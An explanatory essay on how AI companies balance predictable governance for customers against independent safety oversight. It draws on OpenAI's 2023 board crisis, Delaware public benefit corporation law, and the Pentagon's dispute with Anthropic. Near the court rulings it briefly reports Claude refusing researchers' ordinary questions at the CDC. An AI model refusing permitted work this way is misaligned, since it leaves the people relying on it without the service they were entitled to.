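# Predictable governance and independent safety oversight in commercial AI companies

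## What are predictable governance and independent safety oversight?

A company's governance is predictable to the extent that outsiders can foresee who will run it, what rules it will follow in making decisions, and how much notice it will give before changing its service. Independent safety oversight is the review of safety decisions by people who do not gain from the company's profit and who have the information and power to change those decisions. Businesses and governments that build on artificial intelligence (AI) products want predictable suppliers, while people worried about the technology's dangers want someone to be able to stop a product even when stopping it is expensive.

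Both demands were at issue in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within days. That weekend, investors and clients of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, repeatedly asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Israel told all of them that it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The answer mattered a good deal to the clients, and Anthropic was then working with 70% of the largest American banks and insurers, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

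Part of Israel's confidence rested on a legal point. Anthropic had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no shares in the company, which would eventually choose most of its directors. But even the directors chosen by the trustees would owe legal duties to Anthropic's shareholders. TIME observed that these duties would probably prevent them from doing anything as drastic as OpenAI's directors had done, but also limited the trust's influence over the company. The legal duties that reassured a bank therefore also weakened the safety structure. How far a company can offer such reassurance without weakening its safety structure depends in part on company law.

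### Who directs a company, and for whom

Anthropic is a Delaware company, and in Delaware the board of directors is in charge of a company's affairs. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board oversees long-term plans and hires and fires the executives. A chief executive runs the business day to day but keeps the job only as long as the board wishes.

Shareholders normally choose the board. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually also remove a director, with or without cause. Directors who make a decision that investors hate can therefore expect to lose their seats. A company's charter may change this by giving one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause, even if it has little or no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's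 trust, for example, holds special shares that elect a majority of the board but carry no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organization, and sometimes the mission, they serve. Loyalty means not using the position for personal gain and, in an ordinary company, seeking the lawful course that is best for shareholders. Care means considering the important information before deciding and reading critically what management supplies. Courts are lenient about both the quality of a decision and the diligence behind it. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not reopen a decision merely because it turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest, took due care and acted in good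 faith.

However, directors of an ordinary company may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so also benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. An ordinary board can still hold back a dangerous AI product, since a disaster would hurt shareholders too, but it has a much weaker legal justification for accepting a lasting loss to shareholders purely to benefit outsiders.

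One way to avoid this is to put a nonprofit in control. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped profit. The nonprofit's board governed both. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on that board, and that no investor could vote a director out. Under the company's charter, the board's primary duty was to humanity. OpenAI has since reorganised, but control and ownership remain separate. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company and appoints and removes all of its directors, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Legal control does not remove investors' bargaining power. Microsoft also supplied the computers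 that ran OpenAI's products, and Confino pointed out during the 2023 crisis that it could withhold them.

### What a public benefit corporation permits

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

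The balancing requirement is less strict than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Their decision satisfies the requirement if it is informed and disinterested, and if it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion before the listing, at which 2% would have been worth $30 billion, so the lower threshold for listed companies allows many more shareholders to sue. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit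 at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors in July 2026. A private PBC short of capital had agreed to a financing that would take two existing investors from about 25% of its shares to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the committee of directors who had negotiated it. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for shareholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that the court held this could not be the sole aim of a PBC's directors, applied the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions, and dismissed the claims. The case did not concern product safety, but the court's reasoning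 would help a board that delayed a profitable model on safety grounds as much as one that weighed the same evidence and released it.

Israel described the PBC form to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate", which is about right. A company can also give up PBC status. Since 2020, Delaware has not required a supermajority of shareholders to convert a company into a PBC or out of one, according to Cooley. A firmer commitment depends on what else the charter contains and who elects the board.

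### How AI reaches the people who depend on it

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while each extra week of testing gives safety researchers more confidence that a launch would be safe. Testing also matters because a frontier model may have abilities that its developers have not yet found.

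Customers use these models in several ways. The most visible is through an app such as ChatGPT, which Altman said in September has 1.2 billion weekly users, speaking at OpenAI's developer conference (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). Businesses more often use an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to an AI company's model and gets answers. Many pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model processes. API customers never hold a copy of the model, so the supplier can change it, reprice it or switch it off.

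The third route is through a cloud company. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Anthropic's models on their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The resellers are also Anthropic's investors, competitors and suppliers of computing power. A hospital or tax office that buys this way depends on decisions in two companies, or three if it buys a finished product from a software firm that itself uses the cloud. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, notes that model providers who bundle in their own tools and deployment systems can lock in the developers who build on them.

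People who call AI infrastructure mean that other things stop working when it fails. On 3 September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all failed for some hours. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, also had trouble, which it blamed on the faults at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said AI was becoming "operational infrastructure" and advised companies to keep a second model and a fallback procedure ready. By the end of that month, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, including more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic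 IPO prospectus* (2026). Nobody has traced the September failures to a board's decision, but they give some idea of what customers would face if a company suddenly withdrew a model for any other reason.

### Three kinds of predictability

A bank that runs its fraud checks on a model it accesses through an API, for example, wants predictability of service. The model should still be available next quarter and behave much as it does now, and the bank should get enough warning of any change to test a replacement. The bank may also want predictability of the rules, meaning that it knows what would lead the supplier to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, and who would decide. And it may care about predictability of control, meaning who will run the supplier and how anyone could replace them.

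Control of a company can be predictable even when its rules are not. For example, a company can keep the same chief executive for ten years and still retire a model at a month's notice. Anthropic has published unusually detailed plans for its succession. The Standard reported that once most of the founders have left and their special voting share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A customer can learn a lot about control from these plans, but very little about the rules from PBC law. The law requires directors to balance three interests without specifying how much weight to give each, so nobody can work out from it whether a particular model will ship on time.

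Control failed in 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had almost no warning of Altman's dismissal, and afterwards he wanted OpenAI to change how it governed itself. "Surprises are bad," he explained in an interview that Confino quoted.

### Four parts of independence

Independence also has several parts, and an overseer can have some and lack others.

*Appointment* covers who chooses the overseers and who can remove them. A safety committee that the chief executive can replace is in effect only advisory. If investors can remove directors without cause, directors who block one lucrative release may no longer be on the board for the next one.

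The legal standard and the ordinary meaning of independence differ most over money. In Delaware, owning a PBC's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public benefit, so a director with a fortune in shares can legally count as disinterested. Under the definition of independent safety oversight above, the overseer should not gain from the profit at all. Even a nonprofit's directors may be tempted by profit if they also sit on the board of the company it controls, as many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

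Oversight depends on *information*, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. This is sensible for most business decisions but awkward for safety, because the officers who write the reports are often the people whose decision is under review. An honest and diligent overseer who sees only their summary can still approve a bad decision. Outsiders are in an even worse position because, as Aprill also noted, the law does not require companies to disclose much about how they govern themselves.

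*Power to act* means being able to change the decision, whether by requiring more testing, delaying or halting a release, or dismissing an executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, has formal authority to halt a release. Legal documents record such powers, but not whether their holders are willing to use them.

OpenAI's board in 2023 shows that independence and authority may not be enough without reliable information. No investor could remove the directors, and they could dismiss the chief executive, but they publicly complained that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

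### Where the two demands clash

A company can give customers much of what they want without weakening its safety overseer. Suppose a company publishes a rule that it won't sell a new frontier model until a named committee has approved the test results, and that existing customers will keep the old model in the meantime. The committee is as free as before to refuse approval. Customers know who decides and on what evidence, and they can plan for a delay.

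Altman's dismissal had none of this. The directors acted within their powers, but they gave no details of what Altman had been less than candid about, so outsiders who had not foreseen the decision could not understand it afterwards either. The board failed to give notice or explain its decision adequately, and a board can do both without giving up its right to dismiss anyone.

At the other extreme, an overseer who will never act is perfectly predictable but useless. A company that tells clients its directors could never do what OpenAI's directors did moves partway toward this extreme, unless its overseers have another effective way to stop a dangerous release.

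Even well-drafted rules leave a narrower conflict between predictability and independent oversight. Customers can know in advance that a committee will review the next model and roughly how long the review will take, but they can't know what the committee will decide, because a review with a known result would be a formality. Timing is harder when a danger comes to light after a model is already in use, because the dangerous model keeps running during any notice the company gives customers before withdrawing it.

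## What do customers and partners lose when an AI company's governance is unpredictable?

Most customers have no reason to think about who sits on a supplier's board until a dispute there threatens the product. If they get no warning, the first thing they lose is time. A bank, for example, must either wait and hope its supplier recovers or start paying for a switch it may not need.

### How a boardroom dispute reaches a customer

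A dispute usually affects the supplier's staff first. Wahba (2023) reported in *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* that about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and that the head of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left. If engineers resign, the model keeps running on a cloud company's computers, so a customer might notice nothing for weeks. But the work that needs people suffers, such as answering customers, repairing faults, keeping attackers out and training the next model.

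Prices and terms may change next. A supplier short of money or staff may charge more, limit how much each customer can use, or retire older models early. New managers may also rewrite the conditions of use. OpenAI's crisis ended within days, which was too soon to tell whether any of this would have happened there.

If the customer decides to leave, software that uses an API can often call a different model after fairly small changes to the code. Adapting the prompts, the written instructions that the software sends to the model, is harder. Developers usually adjust prompts by trial and error to suit one model. Another model may answer the same prompt in a different format, refuse requests that the first accepted, or make different mistakes. The customer therefore has to rewrite prompts, repeat its tests and, in a regulated business, ask its compliance staff to approve the system again.

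Vetting or replacing an AI model can take the American military months. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department and its cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations on every new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, before anyone may use it in operations. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. When the department decided in March 2026 to remove Claude, it gave its own offices 180 days to do so.

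Customers who stay with one supplier also have to repeat some of this work whenever the supplier replaces a model. According to the court record, Anthropic cannot update Claude the way a software company updates a program, and must train a new model to replace the old one. Customers can plan for a replacement only if the supplier announces it early enough.

### What OpenAI's customers did in November 2023

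While OpenAI's board and staff were fighting over Altman's dismissal, The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over a single weekend. Others approached Google Cloud or Cohere, a smaller AI developer, and many were considering Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which offers copies of OpenAI's models. Charlie Dolan, founder of DSQ Solutions, was among those discussing a move. He said, "We chose OpenAI because of its perceived stability" (Lazzaro, 2023, *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs*).

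Competitors tried to encourage such moves. McKay reported in *OpenAI Customers Exploring Alternatives Amid Company Crisis* that Amazon's cloud business set up a team to answer OpenAI's customers and targeted Morgan Stanley, Snap and the trading firm Jane Street. But McKay also reported that Waseem Daher, the chief executive of the accounting firm Pilot, had seen very little practical effect on his business. OpenAI's products kept working throughout. Less than two weeks after the dismissal, OpenAI published a message from Altman telling staff that "we did not lose a single customer".

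Both reports could be true. The figure of 100 comes from one unnamed person, and an inquiry takes a customer almost no effort. An inquiry is good evidence that the customer was worried enough to look for an alternative, but not that it moved any work or would have done so if the crisis had lasted a month. Altman's statement is weak evidence in the other direction, because few large companies could have finished changing suppliers so quickly and he had an obvious motive to reassure customers. A customer that kept its account but sent half its requests to a competitor would not have counted as lost.

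Morgan Stanley's case shows how hard it would be to separate customers who left OpenAI because of the crisis from those who were leaving anyway. The bank used OpenAI's technology in a chatbot that helped its wealth managers with research. Wahba noted that it had planned to move to Microsoft's services well before the dismissal. McKay wrote that the crisis seemed to have hastened the move, and that the bank was also talking to Anthropic.

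The evidence supports only modest losses. Customers spent time on contingency plans, and some lost confidence in a supplier they had picked for its stability. OpenAI took that loss of confidence seriously. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, promised to improve the company's governance so that customers and partners, among others, "can trust that OpenAI will continue to thrive".

### What Microsoft's contract protected

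Microsoft, which had built its own products on OpenAI's models, had far more to lose than any ordinary customer. Its shares fell by more than 3% in after-hours trading on the Friday of the dismissal, according to GeekWire. In his first response, Nadella said Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" for its plans.

The contract let Microsoft keep using the technology no matter who ran OpenAI, which a board seat would not have guaranteed. But it could not guarantee future models if the people who made them left, so Nadella offered to hire them, which few customers could do. Lazzaro reported that Nadella told an interviewer he wanted Microsoft to be one of people's choices if they were going to leave OpenAI.

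After Altman's return, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, who could hear about decisions but not take part in them. Nadella welcomed the new board as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance" in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). Two months later he said that Microsoft was comfortable with OpenAI's nonprofit structure and did not want more control. "What we just want is good stability," he said, according to Silicon UK's *Nadella Says Microsoft 'Comfortable' With OpenAI Governance*. He had a reason to disclaim any wish for control, since he was also playing down competition concerns about the partnership. Still, his position was consistent with his complaint during the crisis that "surprises are bad", and Microsoft, the partner with the most money at risk, was asking mainly for notice and stability.

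Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could still have lost access to new models through a single board decision. Microsoft's rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had achieved it. Under an agreement of October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirms it. The companies revised their terms again in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell through other clouds, but Microsoft kept the long-term access that protects it from another surprise.

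### How other buyers protect themselves

Buyers without Microsoft's bargaining power can use more than one supplier. Matt McIlwain, an investor at Madrona Venture Group, told GeekWire during the crisis that it showed the need for a variety of models, because "you just truly never know quite what's going to happen". Cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock make this easier by offering several developers' models through one account.

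Many companies have taken this advice, at least in part. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025, 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But a company that writes code with one model and answers customers with another may have no substitute for either. Replacing a supplier appears to be much less common than using several models. Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, found in 2025 that 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already used. Both firms invest in AI developers, and both surveys are more than a year old.

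Customers can also protect themselves by buying the same model through a cloud company. GeekWire suggested in 2023 that customers might find it safer to get OpenAI's models from Azure than from OpenAI. The cloud company has its own engineers and its own contract with the customer, so this helps if the developer loses its staff or its support desk collapses. Customers would still lose access if the developer had to withdraw the model everywhere, as the US government forced Anthropic to do with two models in June 2026.

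Contracts can cover some of the rest. They can require notice before the supplier retires a model. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. An exit clause can let the customer leave without penalty, recover its data and keep the service running during the move. Alexander Kirss, a researcher at the advisory firm Gartner, told Wahba that companies rarely write the risk of a chief executive's departure into a contract, though they should allow for it in their planning. A clause about the consequences, such as a withdrawn model or a long outage, is probably easier to write than one about who runs the supplier.

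European banks and insurers are legally required to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must have an exit plan for technology services that support their critical or important functions. Their contracts for those services must include termination rights, notice periods and a transition period. European supervisors can also designate a technology company as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. Britain's financial regulators have had similar powers since January 2025 over suppliers the Treasury designates. The first European list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A European bank that bought Claude through Amazon could therefore have had a reseller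 under direct supervision while Anthropic, the developer, was not. The rules also leave suppliers free to choose their own directors and decide what they release.

An invented example gives a rough idea of what such protection is worth. Suppose a company estimates that its AI supplier has a 5% chance of failing each year and that it would need 90 days to get a replacement working. Each day without the service costs it $1 million, so its expected loss is 5% of $90 million, or $4.5 million a year. If it pays a standby supplier $1 million a year to cut the gap to 10 days, the expected loss falls to $0.5 million a year, for a total expected cost of $1.5 million.

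On these figures, the standby saves 80 days' losses, or $80 million, each time the main supplier fails, so it is worth buying if the yearly chance of failure is above 1.25%. For a company that loses only $100,000 a day, the same standby would save an expected $0.4 million a year but cost $1 million, so the company would do better to accept the risk. The calculation also assumes that the standby works when needed, which requires someone to keep its prompts and tests up to date. It would not help if both suppliers failed together, and several suppliers did fail together in September 2026.

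Advance notice can be worth as much as a standby. If the supplier in the example gave 60 days' warning and the company used all of it to prepare, the gap would shrink from 90 days to 30. The expected loss would then be $1.5 million a year, the same as the total cost with the standby, including its fee. A promise of notice before most changes is therefore valuable to customers, even if the supplier keeps the right to make every one of those changes.

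### When the customer sees the safety terms as the risk

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about rules the company had put in writing some time before. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The district court found that Anthropic's terms for the department allowed much that it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

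Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to comply, and the company refused the day before. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

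The department objected on grounds of reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor was using Claude in one operation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to the two limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote more generally of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

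Anthropic replied that it did not have the power the department feared. It could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

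Anthropic's rules were fairly predictable. The limits had been the same for about two years, and the customer, not Anthropic, asked for new terms. The exception process Michael described is harder to defend, because a commander who has to call the supplier cannot know the answer in advance.

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it, and that the procurement law Hegseth had used was meant for adversaries who might sabotage a system. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit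 Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as requiring no malice by the supplier, and asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable.

The majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The district court had drawn a different conclusion from what appears to be the same episode. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem promptly after learning of it.

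The department's best argument concerned future models. Even if Anthropic could not change an installed copy, it would shape the next version through training, and the department would eventually need that version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The same is true of anyone who buys frontier models. But the department tests every new version before using it, and the district court noted that the government's record did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. The argument also applies to every other developer, since they all shape their models through training, and a model may still refuse a request when its supplier has agreed to "all lawful uses".

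The designation caused the kind of disruption that customers fear from a supplier. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the district court that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. As in 2023, most of those inquiries show only that customers were worried. None of these customers could have foreseen the problem by studying Anthropic's board, because it came from the government.

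The appeals court's ruling remains in force. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it bars Claude from Defense Department work, including contractors' work for the department, but not from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing.

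Nobody disputes that the department may choose another supplier. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to treating "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a threat to the supply chain. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, an AI company that publishes a safety limit and keeps to it could lose business from both the military and military contractors' defense work, which gives its competitors a reason not to publish one.

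## Why might safety oversight need the power to act against commercial interests?

In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic's own managers gave up business to keep two safety limits. The argument for giving independent overseers the power to make such choices is that managers often won't, because a company that sells a dangerous product bears only part of the damage.

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic used the idea in 2023 to explain why it was creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It wrote that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs they bear, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. The larger the externalities, the less Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public.

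*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that AI can harm people outside the company on very different scales. A chatbot might defame a stranger. A government or a political group might use a model to spread propaganda, and a terrorist might use one to develop a weapon of mass destruction. The damage from such a weapon could far exceed the company's assets, while its shareholders would normally lose no more than they had invested.

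### A release that pays the company and costs society

A company's commercial interests can diverge widely from the interests of safety. In an invented example, a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a new model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, including the loss of the company itself.

The company can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion, which leaves it with an expected gain of $1.5 billion. Society's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Even after counting the company's $2 billion as a gain to society, the release has an expected net cost of $3 billion. A board that looked only at the company's finances would approve the release even if it estimated the danger correctly.

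The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows when one of them changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$1.5 billion | −$3 billion |
| The chance of harm is 0.1% | +$1.95 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| The chance of harm is 5% | −$0.5 billion | −$23 billion |
| The company would lose only $5 billion | +$1.95 billion | −$3 billion |
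| The company would pay for all the harm | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Users gain $4 billion beyond what they pay | +$1.5 billion | +$1 billion |

With the original figures, society is better off without the release if the chance of harm is above 0.4%, but the company has a financial reason to stop only above 4%. An overseer with a veto therefore matters when the chance of harm is between 0.4% and 4%. Outside that range, the same decision is best for both the company and society.

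Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, and two honest reviewers could easily put it on opposite sides of 0.4%. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the chance of a related risk, a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, at 4% within a year and 15% within three. These are subjective estimates for AI in general, so they can't replace the 1% for a single release. But they show that at least one person with a formal role in oversight thinks the danger is well above the level at which the example's two answers diverge.

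Liability affects the company's decision only up to the amount the company can pay. A law making it responsible for the full $500 billion would not change the calculation if it still had only $50 billion to lose. A 1% risk would wipe out the expected profit only if the company had insurance or other backing for $200 billion. And if victims had trouble proving that the model caused their losses, the company might expect to pay much less than it could afford.

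Benefits to users count in favor of release, because people often get more value from a product than they pay for it. If that surplus is more than $3 billion, society gains from the release on average, and an overseer would be wrong to block it.

Waiting is often the better choice. Suppose users do gain the extra $4 billion, and that three more months of testing would halve the chance of harm but cost the company $0.5 billion in profit. If users lost little by waiting, society's expected gain would rise by $2 billion, from $1 billion to $3 billion. But the company's expected gain would fall by $250 million, from $1.5 billion to $1.25 billion, so it would rather release the model now.

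### Rivals and inside knowledge

A company loses more by waiting when it has competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that for-profit rivals can raise more money than a company under nonprofit control and can hire away its engineers, some of whom want to work on the most advanced systems. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, expect companies without safety overseers to take the business that a cautious company turns down, and doubt that overseers at one or two companies would do society much good.

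In the example, a rival might sell an equally dangerous model to the same customers during the three months of testing. The public would then face the original risk, and the cautious company would have given up its $0.5 billion without reducing it. Competition helps explain why managers may refuse to wait, but it also limits what an overseer at one company can achieve. A veto does more good at a company that is well ahead of its rivals, because no one else can offer the same dangerous abilities for a while.

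Managers also know more about the product than anyone who reviews it. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that founders' knowledge advantage is greatest when the technology is new or complex, and that even expert directors rarely catch up because they don't work on it every day. Overseers who distrust the founders may block a safe product because they wrongly suspect that the founders' reassurances are self-interested.

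How risky it is for overseers to rely on managers' reports depends on the product. Weiss contrasts an AI system that controls nuclear missiles with one that picks songs. Anyone can see what would happen if the missile system went wrong, but judging whether it will takes technical skill. The music system is easy to understand, though its effect on a country's culture may not be. Many of the gravest AI risks resemble the missile system, so relying on managers' reports about them is especially risky.

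### Why independent directors may not be enough

Large companies already have directors who are independent in the sense that they don't work for the chief executive. But these directors usually depend on investors for their seats, and companies often pay them in shares. They may be a good check on an executive who is wasting shareholders' money, but in the example, the executive and the shareholders both want the release.

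Public benefit corporation status permits directors to object to commercial decisions but gives them no strong reason to. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published in Tech Policy Press, notes that even directors appointed by a nonprofit may choose profit over purpose. Only shareholders can sue over that choice, and a Lawfare discussion of OpenAI's restructuring raised the question of how often they would sue a company for favoring them too much.

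Weiss thinks the legal form matters less than either its supporters or its critics suppose, because even an ordinary company's directors are well protected when they choose caution. Venture capitalists also rarely sue founders, because they want other founders to accept their money. If Weiss is right, fear of a lawsuit seldom stops a startup's board from acting on safety. Whether the board acts depends more on who can replace the directors and whose cooperation the company cannot do without.

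### Would guardians give in to money?

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors did not choose and who can put a company's mission above investors' wishes. They worry that guardians may do too much, but most critics have feared that guardians will do too little.

Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate law, was among the first to make this criticism after OpenAI's crisis. According to Matteo Gatti's review of his article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Tallarita argued that strict rules against profit-seeking do not bind people who can leave. By hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Even if the rules were perfectly drafted, investors would prefer companies that left more room for profit.

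The Harvard Law Review note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) examines who applies the pressure. It takes the phrase "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were describing companies with many small shareholders. A bidder might offer such shareholders a high price for their company and plan to raise its profits by polluting. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the polluting strategy themselves.

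OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders, but the note argues that employees and suppliers were the greater danger. Both companies gave them shares or similar rights to future profits, making them "superstakeholders". Like any investor, they want the company's value to rise, but they can also cripple it by withdrawing their work or computing power. OpenAI's staff had a great deal at stake, since a sale of employees' shares completed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

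This is a plausible explanation of why so many employees threatened to leave, though the note describes it as speculation. Some may have admired Altman or been angry that the board would not explain itself. Employees on fixed salaries might also have signed, since they would have lost their jobs if the company collapsed.

One option in the note is to pay staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. However, someone has to decide whether it has met them, and a board that has come to favor profit is a poor judge. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The company could instead borrow cheaply from investors who share its mission, on terms that turn the debt into shares if the founders abandon that mission. It could then pay suppliers and staff in cash, but few investors are likely to lend the sums that AI requires.

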